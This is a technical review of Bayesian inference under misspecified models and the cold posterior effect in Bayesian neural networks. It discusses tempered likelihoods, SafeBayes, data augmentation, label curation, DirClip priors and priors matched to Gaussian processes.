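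Convergence to a wrong answer can be unusually fast. In one of Kleijn and van der Vaart's examples, the data come from a standard Gaussian, which has mean 0, but the model allows only means of 1 or more. The posterior concentrates at 1, and its width shrinks as 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n. With 10,000 observations, it typically extends about 0.0001 above 1.

For regression, Kleijn and van der Vaart assume that y = f₀(x) plus noise that is independent of x. If the likelihood is Gaussian and the true noise is not, the posterior concentrates around f₀ plus the mean of the noise, provided that the model contains this function, all its functions share a common bound and large errors are rare enough. If the noise has mean b, the estimated function is therefore too high by b everywhere, and the wrong noise distribution causes no shift when b is zero. A neural network can usually express the shifted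 function by changing the constant added to its output, so it fits biased data as easily as unbiased data.

Under a Laplace likelihood, the posterior instead concentrates around f₀ plus the median of the noise. Suppose that all the outputs have standard Gaussian noise and 10% of them are also too high by 10. The noise, including this shift, has a mean of 1 but a median of only 0.14. Changing the likelihood therefore removes 86% of the bias in the limit, which no ordinary prior over the function could do. The change helps because only a minority of the outputs are shifted. If every output were too high by 1, the mean and the median would shift equally, and changing the likelihood would not reduce the bias.

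*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews losses that can replace the negative log-likelihood in Bayes' rule. Because −log p grows without limit as p goes to zero, a few outliers to which the model assigns very low probability can dominate the fit. A robust loss limits their influence and changes where the posterior converges. However, the user also has to choose the loss's scale, because doubling a loss narrows the posterior without moving the loss's minimum.

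Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that a misspecified posterior's uncertainty is also unreliable. For example, if a model assumes a noise standard deviation of 1 but the true value is 2, its 95% intervals for the mean contain the true mean only 67% of the time, at every sample size.

Using variational inference doesn't prevent convergence to the wrong parameter value. In *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, Wang and Blei proved that, with enough data, the variational posterior centres on the same value as the exact posterior, which is the value that brings the model closest to the distribution that generated the data.

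### When only the noise model is wrong

Reaching these limits can require a very large amount of data, even if the model contains the true function. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) demonstrated this with ordinary linear regression in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*.

In Grünwald and van Ommen's simplest experiment, a coin toss decides how to generate each observation. On heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and y is pure Gaussian noise. On tails, x and y are both exactly zero. The true regression function is therefore zero everywhere. The model consists of polynomials of degree up to 50, so it contains this function. Its only fault is that it assumes the same noise variance at every x. With 100 observations, the posterior mean was a wavy curve, far from zero at most inputs, even though the points at zero lie exactly on the true function. When Grünwald and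 van Ommen fitted the same model without those points, it performed very well.

Their main experiments used up to 50 independent Gaussian inputs, only four of which affected the output. Again, half of the observations were exactly zero. Until about n = 100, the squared error of the Bayesian predictions was about three times that of the best model in the set. The predictions eventually recovered, but much later than they would have with a correct noise model. Doubling the candidate inputs to 100 delayed the recovery further, but made almost no difference when the noise model was correct. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with infinitely many inputs the posterior would never recover. Grünwald and Langford had already proved a similar result for a more artificial classification problem.

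This happens because averaging changes the predicted noise. In the polynomial example, the curves in the posterior agree near x = 0, where half of the data lie, and disagree elsewhere. Their average predicts y precisely near zero and less precisely elsewhere, which matches the real pattern of the noise. No single curve can do this, because each has constant noise. Bayes' rule gives more weight to predictions that assign the data higher probability, so it favours a mixture of wavy curves that describes the noise well, even though their mean is a poor estimate of the function. Until about n = 100, the mixture's predictive probabilities were better than those of the best single model.

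Kleijn and van der Vaart's regression theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the noise is independent of the input.

Grünwald and van Ommen tried several other priors, and most failed too, including Zellner's g-prior. One informative prior from the regression literature worked quite well, until they increased the share of points at zero. Their own remedy raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

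p_η(w | D) ∝ p(D | w)^η p(w)

They call η the learning rate, though it is unrelated to the step size in gradient descent. At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the data have no effect. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. For each candidate value, it goes through the observations in order and calculates the average loss of single models drawn from the current posterior when they predict the next observation. It then picks the value with the lowest total loss. Because it scores the models one at a time, mixing them to imitate the noise does not lower the loss.

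In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose η ≈ 0.4, and its predictions were close to the true function. In the main experiments, it needed about twice as many observations as with a correct noise model. This is about the best one could hope for, since half of the observations carried little information.

A narrower weight prior can have the same effect. In a version of the experiment that always included all 50 inputs, with a Gaussian prior on their coefficients, raising the likelihood to the power η gave exactly the same posterior mean as multiplying the prior variance by η. So a prior of the right width would have corrected the predictions. Choosing that width by maximising the evidence, a common Bayesian method, failed badly. Choosing η by cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fit, worked with squared error but failed with log loss.

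For a neural network, this equivalence holds exactly for the MAP estimate, where halving η has the same effect as doubling the weight decay. It does not hold for a full posterior, because a lower η also widens the posterior along directions that the data determine well. The best η need not be below 1, because curated labels may be less noisy than the likelihood assumes, which would justify a sharper posterior. This is one proposed explanation of cold posteriors.

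Grünwald and van Ommen describe their data as "evilly chosen" and say further study is needed to determine whether real data cause similar trouble. When they gave the points at zero a little scatter, the effects shrank but did not disappear. Jewson adds that a single learning rate cannot generally correct the uncertainty of every parameter.

### Why the posterior average is not optimal

In another of Grünwald and van Ommen's examples, the model contains only two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, but the real coin is fair. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which gives posterior odds of about 2²⁰⁰ to one for whichever coin fits better. Prior odds of a million to one against that coin would offset a difference of only ten. The posterior therefore puts almost all its probability on one of two equally wrong coins, and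 which one depends on chance.

Yet the model could make the best possible predictions. Giving each coin a weight of one half yields a 50% probability of heads and an average log loss of 1 bit per toss, compared with 1.32 bits for either coin alone.

Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, gives a general account of this failure. Let q be any distribution over weights that one might use for averaging. Jensen's inequality states that

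−log E_q[p(y | w)] ≤ E_q[−log p(y | w)]

The left-hand side is the loss of the averaged prediction, which is what matters to the user. The right-hand side is the average loss of the individual models. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the best single model, where the right-hand side is lowest. Masegosa proves that this also minimises the left-hand side only if no average of models predicts better than that single model. This condition always holds when the model is correctly specified, because the best single model is then the true distribution.

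Suppose again that a regression model assumes a noise standard deviation of 1 when the true value is 2. The ideal distribution for averaging would give the intercept a variance of 3, which added to the assumed noise variance of 1 equals the true noise variance of 4. But the intercept's posterior variance shrinks to zero as n grows, even with a wide prior on the intercept, so the predictions become too confident.

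Masegosa's remedy subtracts a term V(q), which measures how much the models' predictions disagree, and minimises

E_q[average training loss] − V(q) + KL(q, prior)/n

Without V(q), this is ordinary variational inference. V(q) rewards diversity among the models, so q need not collapse to a point. The last term still shrinks as n grows, so the prior's influence also fades here, and any lasting improvement comes from changing the objective.

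Masegosa tested the method on Fashion-MNIST clothing images and CIFAR-10, using networks with 20 hidden units. The networks classified each image and predicted its lower half from its upper half. The variational version generally gave better predictive probabilities than standard variational inference. The exception was classification on CIFAR-10, where no variational method beat the MAP estimate. Masegosa suspects that the cause was a poor prior or an oversimplified approximation, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations because every network had the same standard Gaussian prior. Ensembles trained with the diversity term did best.

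With SafeBayes, Grünwald and van Ommen want the posterior to concentrate near the best single model. Masegosa has a different aim and identifies that concentration as the problem. A user who wants an accurate regression function benefits from concentration, as in the polynomial example, where the averaged curve was wrong although its predictive probabilities were good. Diversity helps when the user wants accurate probabilities for the next observation but no single weight setting can provide them. Grünwald and van Ommen recommend standard Bayes to anyone interested only in log loss.

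### A prior built from outside labels

Experiments on neural networks rarely both vary the prior and bias the data. Cheng and colleagues compared four families of priors on standard benchmarks but explicitly left likelihood misspecification aside. We found no study that varies the prior of a Bayesian neural network to counter label noise, and none from 2025 or 2026 that does so to counter selection bias or spurious features. In the nearest earlier example, *Mind the GAP*, Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed a prior against spurious features.

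One of their data sets, Waterbirds, combines pictures of birds with separate backgrounds. In 95% of the training images, waterbirds appear over water and landbirds over land, so a network can do well by classifying the background. In another, CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, but only 1% of the training images show blond men. In the third, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are misleadingly common in the contradictions. Most of the labels in all three data sets may well be correct, but the bias lies in how often each label occurs with a particular background, gender or word.

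Rudner and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst group, such as blond men. They used a smaller data set with group labels to construct a prior whose logarithm is, up to a constant,

−(1/2τ²)‖w − μ‖² − λ × (average loss on the group-labelled data)

The first term is an ordinary Gaussian centred on μ. The second gives high density to weights that classify the group-labelled examples well, counting examples from rare groups more heavily. The researchers calculate the loss on these examples after moving the weights a short distance in the direction that increases it fastest, so the prior also favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly.

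They took networks already trained on the biased data and continued training them with the new prior. The table compares the resulting worst-group accuracy with that of ordinary training and deep feature reweighting, an earlier method that retrains only the last layer on group-balanced data.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
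| Deep feature reweighting | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |
| Group-aware prior, last layer only | 93.2% | 90.2% | 74.3% |
| Group-aware prior, all layers | 93.8% | 90.2% | 77.8% |

The price was a lower average accuracy, which fell from 98.1% to 95.6% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.5% on CelebA.

Most of these large improvements probably come from the group labels, since deep feature reweighting used the same kind of labels and did nearly as well. The small shift of the weights also helped, raising the last-layer version's score on CelebA from 83.2% to 90.2%. The group-labelled set contained 1,199 images for Waterbirds and 19,867 for CelebA, and the researchers used 85% of each to build the prior. The prior's second term has the form of a log-likelihood for these extra examples, so it plays the same part as readings of a reference object in the measurement example. Someone who knew that backgrounds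 are misleading but had no such examples could not have built this prior.

Rudner and colleagues calculated only a MAP estimate, so their experiment does not show how the full posterior would behave. Their objective sums the training loss over all n examples but keeps λ fixed. With a much larger biased dataset, the user would have to increase λ to keep the prior's influence the same.

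## The cold posterior effect and whether the prior is to blame

A full posterior can predict worse than a MAP estimate even on ordinary test data. In 2020, researchers reported that networks with Gaussian weight priors classified images and film reviews much better after the researchers artificially sharpened the posterior. This is called the cold posterior effect. Bayes' rule doesn't justify this sharpening, so the effect suggests a problem with the prior, the likelihood or the inference. It therefore tests the fifth premise of the standard argument, that inference is accurate, and shows how much the prior still matters at realistic sample sizes.

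### Two ways to cool a posterior

The usual definition raises the whole posterior to a power set by a temperature T:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

T = 1 is Bayes' rule. A temperature below 1 gives a cold posterior, which puts more of its probability near its peaks, and as T approaches zero only MAP estimates remain. The other definition cools only the likelihood:

p_T(w | D) ∝ p(D | w)^(1/T) p(w)

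This is Grünwald and van Ommen's formula with η = 1/T. In their polynomial example, SafeBayes gave η = 0.4, which corresponds to T = 2.5, a warm posterior.

Estimating a single mean shows the difference between cooling the whole posterior and cooling only the likelihood. With σ = τ = 1 and ten measurements, the prior has a weight of 9% and the posterior variance is 0.09. Cooling the whole posterior to T = 0.1 reduces the variance to 0.009 but leaves the prior's weight at 9%. Cooling only the likelihood to the same temperature is equivalent to counting every measurement ten times, so the variance falls to 0.01 and the prior's weight to 1%.

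With a Gaussian prior, the two definitions are equivalent up to a change in the prior's variance. Raising a Gaussian of variance τ² to the power 1/T gives a Gaussian of variance Tτ², so cooling the whole posterior is the same as cooling the likelihood and narrowing the prior. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, point out that the choice of definition therefore makes no practical difference if the experimenter also tries enough prior widths.

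If the true weights came from the prior and the labels from the likelihood, no temperature could beat T = 1 on average. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) tested this on networks with one to three hidden layers of ten units, using labels from a network drawn from the prior. T = 1 was best, both under HMC and under the stochastic-gradient sampler used for the paper's larger networks.

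### The original experiments

On real data, Wenzel and colleagues found the opposite. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a network with convolutional and recurrent layers on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Every weight had a standard Gaussian prior. On CIFAR-10, accuracy improved markedly once T fell below 0.1, and it stayed high down to T = 0.0001. At T = 1, the Bayesian average did worse than a single network from ordinary training. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

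In a later run of the same code, cooling from T = 1 to T = 0.1 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.5% to 91.1%. It also reduced the cross-entropy, the average −log probability that the network gives the correct class, from 0.38 to 0.28.

Other researchers had been using cold posteriors for years, sometimes unintentionally. Wenzel and colleagues list one paper whose temperature of 1/√n came from a programming mistake, another that also tempered by accident, and a third that counted each image five times to allow for data augmentation. Researchers using variational inference often multiplied the term that keeps the approximation close to the prior by a factor between 1/2 and 1/100,000. In early 2020, Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian network that performed well at T = 1.

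They then looked for a fault in the sampler. The effect persisted at every batch size from 32 to 256, and the sampler passed two checks that compare its statistics with known theoretical values. Drawing more samples would not have helped either, according to their analysis of how the error depends on the number of samples. That left the likelihood and the prior, and they mainly suspected the prior.

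### What draws from the prior reveal

Wenzel and colleagues drew random weights for ResNet-20 from the standard Gaussian prior and ran the network on the CIFAR-10 training images. With each draw, the network assigned nearly all the images to the same one or few classes. These classes differed between draws, and the class probabilities averaged over 100 draws were close to uniform. The prior therefore favoured functions that hardly respond to the image, without favouring any particular class.

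Nobody believes this about photographs, but the posterior does not necessarily have the same fault. A network that ignores its input has a loss of at least log 10 ≈ 2.3 per image when the ten classes are equally common, or 115,000 over 50,000 images. A network with an average loss of 0.3 has a total loss of 15,000. The likelihood is therefore higher for the better network by a factor of e^100,000, which looks like enough to overcome any prior.

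However, ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights. Suppose a good classifier requires each weight to fall in a range that holds 69% of its prior probability. The prior probability that all the weights meet this mild restriction is 0.69^270,000, or about e^(−100,000), which cancels the whole advantage. So 50,000 images may not be enough for the prior's influence to fade, and only experiments can determine whether it has.

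Wenzel and colleagues tried five prior variances from 0.001 to 10. The best temperature was well below 1 for all of them, and at a variance of 0.001 the network did badly at every temperature. So the width of the Gaussian prior was not the cause, or at least not the only one. In fully connected networks, the effect became stronger with more layers or more units per layer. One would expect this from a bad prior, because a larger network has more weights to determine from the same images, but other faults might also grow with network size.

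In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) give a further reason not to judge a prior by the networks sampled from it. They varied the width of a Gaussian prior for ResNet-20 and measured the network's confidence, the highest probability it assigns to any class. Networks sampled from wider priors were more confident. But after training at T = 1, the posterior's confidence was low for every width, while a cold posterior could reach 99% even under a prior whose sampled networks had 10% confidence, the lowest possible value with ten classes.

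### Heavy-tailed and correlated priors

If the Gaussian prior causes the cold posterior effect, a better prior should remove it. Fortuin and colleagues tested the priors they had derived from trained weights, again with stochastic-gradient sampling and five chains for each setting. In fully connected networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST, Laplace and Student priors clearly improved accuracy and predictive probabilities at T = 1, and the effect disappeared or reversed. The result also held with two to four layers and with prior variances four times larger or smaller.

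This is the clearest evidence against the Gaussian prior, because changing only the prior improved the ordinary Bayesian posterior. It also shows that the choice of prior still matters with 60,000 images, even for a small network. (Heavy tails also have theoretical advantages when the network grows with the data.) However, on MNIST the heavy-tailed priors gave less well-calibrated probabilities for rotated digits.

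In convolutional networks, heavy-tailed priors removed the cold posterior effect, but all the priors performed about equally well at T = 1. Lowering the temperature improved the networks with Gaussian priors and worsened those with heavy-tailed priors. The absence of the effect therefore doesn't by itself show that a prior is good, because it may only mean that cooling no longer helps.

The correlated prior gives the weights at two positions in a filter a covariance of exp(−distance), so direct neighbours have a correlation of 0.37 and diagonal neighbours 0.24. With this prior, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 predicted better than with the isotropic Gaussian, but mostly at low temperatures, so the cold posterior effect grew instead of shrinking. Fortuin and colleagues suggest that networks overfit at very low temperatures and that the correlated prior reduces this overfitting. If so, the prior improved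 predictions without correcting whatever was wrong at T = 1.

On nine small regression data sets, T = 1 was best, and Gaussian, Laplace and Student priors performed similarly. These results are less reliable because the chains had evidently not explored the same posterior. A standard check, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, gave values between about 1.5 and 2.5, when it should give a value close to 1.

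### Changing the amount of data

Noci and colleagues kept the prior fixed and varied its influence by changing the size of the training set. A prior has more influence when data are scarce, so if a bad prior causes the cold posterior effect, the effect should be stronger with a smaller training set.

They first trained ResNet-20 with a standard Gaussian prior and no data augmentation on all the training images of SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. T = 1 was close to optimal. They then trained on random subsets of 4,096 to 32,768 images, leaving the images and labels unchanged and keeping the number of training steps the same. The cold posterior effect appeared, and it was strongest for the smallest subsets.

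This can happen through weights that the data leave undetermined. Suppose a prediction depends on one such weight, which has a prior standard deviation of 1 but is typically about 0.1 in good networks. The weight's posterior is the same as its prior, so it adds a variance of 1 to the prediction when the right amount is 0.01. Cooling the whole posterior to T = 0.01 would give the right variance, and so would a prior with a standard deviation of 0.1. As n grows, the data determine more of the weights, so cooling has less to correct.

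Noci and colleagues call their result a strong indication that the prior is at fault. It is strong but not conclusive, because a faulty noise model in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression also caused harm at small n but not at larger n. The remedy there, however, was a warm posterior. The SVHN experiment also used a single prior, so it does not identify a better one.

In a toy problem from the same study, the data form two round clusters in the plane, and the best possible classifier is a straight line between them. A network with one hidden layer can represent that line, but with 32 training points its average prediction at T = 1 had a more complicated boundary than at T = 0.01. The effect was again stronger for smaller n. Noci and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian prior gives too much weight to complicated functions, which cooling offsets, whereas Grünwald and van Ommen's prior favoured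 simple functions and needed the opposite correction. Noci and colleagues had not tested this explanation on real images.

### Data augmentation

Engineers usually train image classifiers on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images. This data augmentation teaches the network that such changes do not affect the class, but it also makes the likelihood hard to define. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) identified augmentation as the main cause of the cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10.

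They reran Wenzel and colleagues' code with and without data augmentation, and with two ways of normalising the network's activations, batch normalisation and filter response normalisation. Batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the other images in the batch, which is incompatible with a proper likelihood. Filter response normalisation avoids this dependence.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 | Cross-entropy at T = 1 | Cross-entropy at T = 0.1 |
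|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Cooling improved accuracy by about four percentage points with data augmentation but reduced it without augmentation. The prior was the same in both cases, so a bad prior alone cannot explain the effect in this setting. But the cold networks with augmentation were the most accurate, and turning augmentation off removed the effect mainly by making the cold networks worse.

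Data augmentation probably contributes to the cold posterior effect because the usual implementation undercounts the data. When training uses K altered copies of every image, this implementation averages the log-likelihood over the copies, so each copy counts as 1/K of an observation. If the copies were independent, each should count in full, which would mean cooling the likelihood to T = 1/K. They are not independent, so the right temperature presumably lies between 1/K and 1. Marek and colleagues credit Sanyam Kapoor and colleagues with showing that this undercounting softens the likelihood and makes the network fit its training data too loosely.

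Augmentation does not fully explain the effect. *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021) treats augmentation in a more principled way and still finds it. Noci and colleagues found the effect on small data subsets without augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues also found it on IMDB without augmentation, but that result is less certain because Izmailov and colleagues got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, instead of the reported 81%, when they ran the published code with its default settings.

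### Results from HMC

Izmailov and colleagues also ran HMC on the same kinds of network, using 512 specialised processors and no augmentation. The CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. Accuracy at T = 1 was 89.6%, against 88.5% for an ensemble of 50 networks and 83.4% for a single one. On IMDB, they compared six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy and predictive probabilities. They did not vary the temperature on CIFAR-10, so the evidence that cooling is unnecessary there comes from the sampler that needs less computation and from the strong HMC result at T = 1.

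They also varied the prior. On both data sets a wide range of Gaussian variances worked well, and every variance they tried beat ordinary training, though very narrow priors did some harm. On IMDB, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with the heavier-tailed logistic distribution. Differences this small mean little, because each figure comes from 80 samples of a single chain.

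The IMDB network has far more weights than there are reviews, so log prior density varied much more between weight vectors than log-likelihood did. Most weights had nearly the same spread in the posterior as in the prior, but changing the prior family hardly changed the predictions. A prior can dominate the posterior density over weights without dominating the posterior over functions, as in the linear network whose weights looked like prior draws after it had learned the slope perfectly.

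Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the architecture matters more than the weight prior and that there is no strong evidence against the Gaussian. That conclusion is consistent with their use of full data sets and fairly similar priors, and it does not contradict the results on small subsets of SVHN, where the prior has more influence. It applies only to test data like the training data, because their Gaussian prior seriously hurt performance under covariate shift.

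### Curated labels

Laurence Aitchison proposed in 2020 that the labels are responsible. The creators of benchmark data sets discard ambiguous images, so the remaining labels are more certain than the likelihood assumes. In his model, S people label each image independently, and the image enters the data set only if they all agree. The probability that all of them choose class y is

p(y | x, w)^S

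which is the likelihood at a temperature of T = 1/S. Suppose that three people look at a blurred photograph and each says "cat" with probability 0.9 and "dog" with probability 0.1. They all say "cat" with probability 0.729 and "dog" with probability 0.001, and otherwise the image is thrown out. If it stays in, its label is "cat" 99.9% of the time. On this account a cold likelihood is simply the correct one, and the prior has nothing to do with it.

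According to Noci and colleagues, Ben Adlam and colleagues showed that cooling can help in Gaussian process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula, if the model overestimates the noise. For instance, if the model assumes a noise variance of 1 and the true value is 0.1, raising the likelihood to the power 10 corrects the variance. A cold posterior effect can therefore occur even when inference is exact.

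But curation does not seem to explain the effect on the standard benchmarks. CIFAR-10's labellers were told to reject doubtful images, and people also checked SVHN, yet neither data set showed the effect without data augmentation. Noci and colleagues then simulated curation by sampling several labels for each image from a trained network and keeping only the images whose labels agreed. The cold posterior effect appeared when they curated both the training and test images, but not when they curated only the training images. So strong curation can produce the effect, at least if the network is also used on equally clear images, but the curation of the real data sets was evidently weaker.

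### Underfitting

Augmentation, overestimated label noise and a poor prior can all make the posterior fit the training data too loosely. Cooling the likelihood always tightens the fit. If λ = 1/T, then

d/dλ E[log p(D | w)] = Var[log p(D | w)]

where the average and the variance are over the posterior at that temperature. A variance is never negative, so the sampled networks' average fit to the training data cannot get worse as T falls. Whether this also improves predictions depends on how closely the networks fitted at T = 1.

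*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a misspecified prior or likelihood leads to a cold posterior effect only if the resulting Bayesian posterior underfits. This explains why cooling remedies such different faults, and why it did harm without augmentation. The argument does not determine whether the prior or the likelihood is at fault in a given case.

The same work shows that a cold posterior is also an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different prior and likelihood. For a classifier with a cooled likelihood, the algebra is short. The powers p(y | x, w)^(1/T) do not add up to one over the classes, so they are not probabilities. Write Z(x, w) for their sum and divide by it:

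q(y | x, w) = p(y | x, w)^(1/T) / Z(x, w)

Then

p(D | w)^(1/T) p(w) = [Πᵢ q(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)] × [p(w) Πᵢ Z(xᵢ, w)]

The first bracket is a proper likelihood. The second acts as a new prior, which depends on the training inputs but not on their labels.

This new prior favours confident networks. With two classes and T = 0.5, Z is 0.5 for an image to which the network gives 50% probability for each class, and 0.98 for one that it classifies with 99% confidence. Over 100 images, a network that is this confident about all of them gains a factor of about 10²⁹ over one that is always undecided. So cooling gives the same posterior over weights as a sharper likelihood combined with a prior belief that the labels contain little noise. Taking the new model literally would also mean predicting with q, whereas users of cold posteriors normally predict with the original probabilities.

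### Priors that demand confidence

Marek and colleagues asked whether a prior could replace cooling, with the standard likelihood and T = 1. In regression, the user can reduce the noise variance if the data are clean, but the usual likelihood for classification has no such setting. They therefore looked for a prior that favours confident predictions.

The obvious candidate is a Dirichlet distribution over the predicted class probabilities ŷ₁, …, ŷ_K:

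log p(ŷ) = (α − 1) Σₖ log ŷₖ + constant

If α is below 1, the density rises as any of the probabilities approaches zero, so it favors confident predictions. Kapoor and colleagues tried to use this density as a prior over weights, but training diverged. Marek and colleagues explain that this happens because a network can always bring a probability closer to zero by increasing its weights, which makes the density grow without limit. The density's integral over all weight vectors is infinite and remains infinite after multiplying by the likelihood, so there is no valid posterior to sample from.

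Kapoor and colleagues worked around the problem with an approximation that performed as well as a cold posterior on CIFAR-10 with augmentation. Marek and colleagues show that this approximation changes the likelihood as well as the prior. When they tested the two changes separately, neither matched the cold posterior, so the earlier result was not evidence that a prior alone is enough to match it.

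The DirClip prior caps the Dirichlet density, which makes the posterior valid. At T = 1, it nearly matches the performance of a cold posterior. Sampling can still become unstable because the prior's gradient sometimes outweighs the likelihood's, and starting from a pretrained network is safer. Another prior, the "confidence prior", converges to a cold likelihood as the temperature falls. It has so many local peaks that sampling from it is almost impossible, so its value is theoretical.

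DirClip is the best evidence that changing the prior can achieve most of what cooling does. Unlike a Gaussian or Laplace prior, it evaluates the network's predictions on the training images, with one term for each image. It therefore grows with n, as the likelihood does, and its influence need not fade as data accumulate. It also compensates for a fault in the likelihood, which overstates the noise in the labels. This depends on the user knowing that the labels are clean, because on noisy labels DirClip would encourage the network to memorise mistakes.

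### Approximate inference

Most users lack the compute for HMC or long stochastic-gradient chains. Cheng and colleagues studied seven methods that need less. Two of them, Bayes by Backprop and IVON, are forms of mean-field variational inference, which gives each weight an independent Gaussian. A third is a Laplace approximation that also treats the network as linear around the MAP estimate. The other four train a small group of networks together and keep them from all converging to the same solution, two by pushing their weights apart and two by pushing their predictions apart.

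They combined these methods with Gaussian, Laplace, Student and Cauchy priors, although the Laplace approximation worked only with some of these priors. They used convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, all without data augmentation. They cooled the whole posterior, from T = 1 down to 10^(−7), and trained three networks with different random seeds for each setting.

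The prior family made little difference, while the inference method mattered much more. For a given method and data set, the four priors' accuracy curves nearly coincided at all temperatures, even though a Cauchy prior has far heavier tails than a Gaussian. Both variational methods showed a pronounced cold posterior effect and had the weakest results even at their best temperature. The Laplace approximation did well on predictive probabilities but was poorly calibrated, and its response to temperature varied. Ensembles whose networks repelled each other in weight space were almost insensitive to temperature, and those whose networks repelled each other in their predictions were slightly sensitive. These ensembles often matched or beat ordinary training.

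HMC at T = 1 performed well without augmentation, and the stochastic-gradient sampler needed no cooling on the full image sets. The cold posterior effect seen with variational inference under similar conditions therefore probably comes from the approximation. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 result by James Odgers and colleagues, who found that mean-field variational inference can overestimate the variance of predictions while underestimating the variance of the weights, and that cooling partly corrects this.

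A linear example shows how both errors can occur together. Suppose the output is the sum of 100 weights with standard Gaussian priors, and we observe it 100 times with unit noise. The exact posterior variance is 0.01 for the sum but 0.99 for each weight, because the weights can vary widely as long as they compensate for one another. Independent Gaussians cannot represent this compensation. The best mean-field approximation gives each weight a variance of 0.0099, which is 100 times too small, but these variances add up to 0.99 for the sum, which is 99 times too large. Cooling the whole posterior to T = 0.01 brings the variance of the sum back to about 0.01 but makes the weight variances even less accurate.

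A different Gaussian prior would be a poor remedy here. To reduce the approximate variance of the sum to 0.01, the prior standard deviation of each weight would have to fall from 1 to about 0.01, but that prior would also pull the estimated sum halfway to zero. Cooling does not move the estimate, because it sharpens the prior and the likelihood equally.

The weak influence of the prior in these experiments is therefore partly due to the methods. Fortuin and colleagues had already noticed that their priors all performed alike under mean-field variational inference but gave different results under sampling. They suspected that the independence assumption makes the approximate posterior too crude for the prior to matter much. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave like Bayesian Models?* supports this caution, since it found that common approximate methods do not update consistently as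 data arrive.

Cheng and colleagues also note that they tested only simple prior families that treat the weights alike, fixed each prior's width and other settings in advance, and did only limited tuning. They chose training settings by validation accuracy, which may have favoured accurate classification over good uncertainty estimates. They do not conclude that priors are unimportant, but they advise users to choose the inference method first, then tune the temperature on validation data, and only then choose between simple prior families.

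## Priors built to carry knowledge about the target function

The simple priors that Cheng and colleagues compared include no knowledge about the task. Yet users often know something about the function they want to learn, such as how smooth it is, how many of the inputs matter or which physical law it obeys. Translating such knowledge into a distribution over weights by hand is hard, so most methods adjust the weight prior automatically until the functions drawn from it have the desired properties.

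### Matching a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a convenient way to describe the desired function, because the parameters of its kernel are easy to interpret. A common choice is

K(x, x′) = α² exp(−‖x − x′‖²/l²)

In a Gaussian process prior, the amplitude α is the typical size of the function's values, and the lengthscale l is roughly how far the input has to move before the output changes much. The variance of a weight prior has no such clear meaning. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Tran, Rossi and colleagues, 2020) shows that functions drawn from tanh networks with a standard Gaussian weight prior become flatter as layers are added, and are close to horizontal lines at eight layers. Tran, Rossi and colleagues therefore choose a Gaussian process first and then tune the weight prior to imitate it.

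They measure the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that draws from one distribution must move to turn it into the other. For two zero-mean Gaussians with standard deviations a and b, this is 0.80|a − b|. Suppose the network is f(x; w) = wx and the target process has a standard deviation of 2 at x = 1, the only input of interest. A zero-mean Gaussian prior on w with standard deviation τ = 1 gives a distance of 0.80, and τ = 2 gives an exact match. For the two-weight network f(x; w) = w₂w₁x, independent zero-mean Gaussian priors can't match the target exactly, because a product of two Gaussians has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so tuning can only find the closest available prior.

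For a real network, the method compares functions at a finite set of inputs. If f is the vector of a function's values at those inputs, the distance equals

max over φ of E_GP[φ(f)] − E_NN[φ(f)]

where the averages are over draws from the Gaussian process and from the network's prior, and φ can be any function with |φ(f) − φ(g)| ≤ ‖f − g‖. Tran and colleagues use a second neural network for φ. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

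1. Choose the inputs. For regression, they used 100 at a time, of which 70 came from the training data and 30 were random points in the input domain.
2. Train φ for 200 steps to make the difference as large as possible, drawing new functions from both distributions at each step.
3. Change the parameters of the weight prior by one gradient step to make the difference smaller.

In the simplest version, these parameters are one variance for each layer's weights and one for its additive constants. A hierarchical version puts a prior on each variance and tunes that prior instead, so the training data can still adjust the variances. The researchers usually draw α and l at random too, which makes the target a mixture of Gaussian processes.

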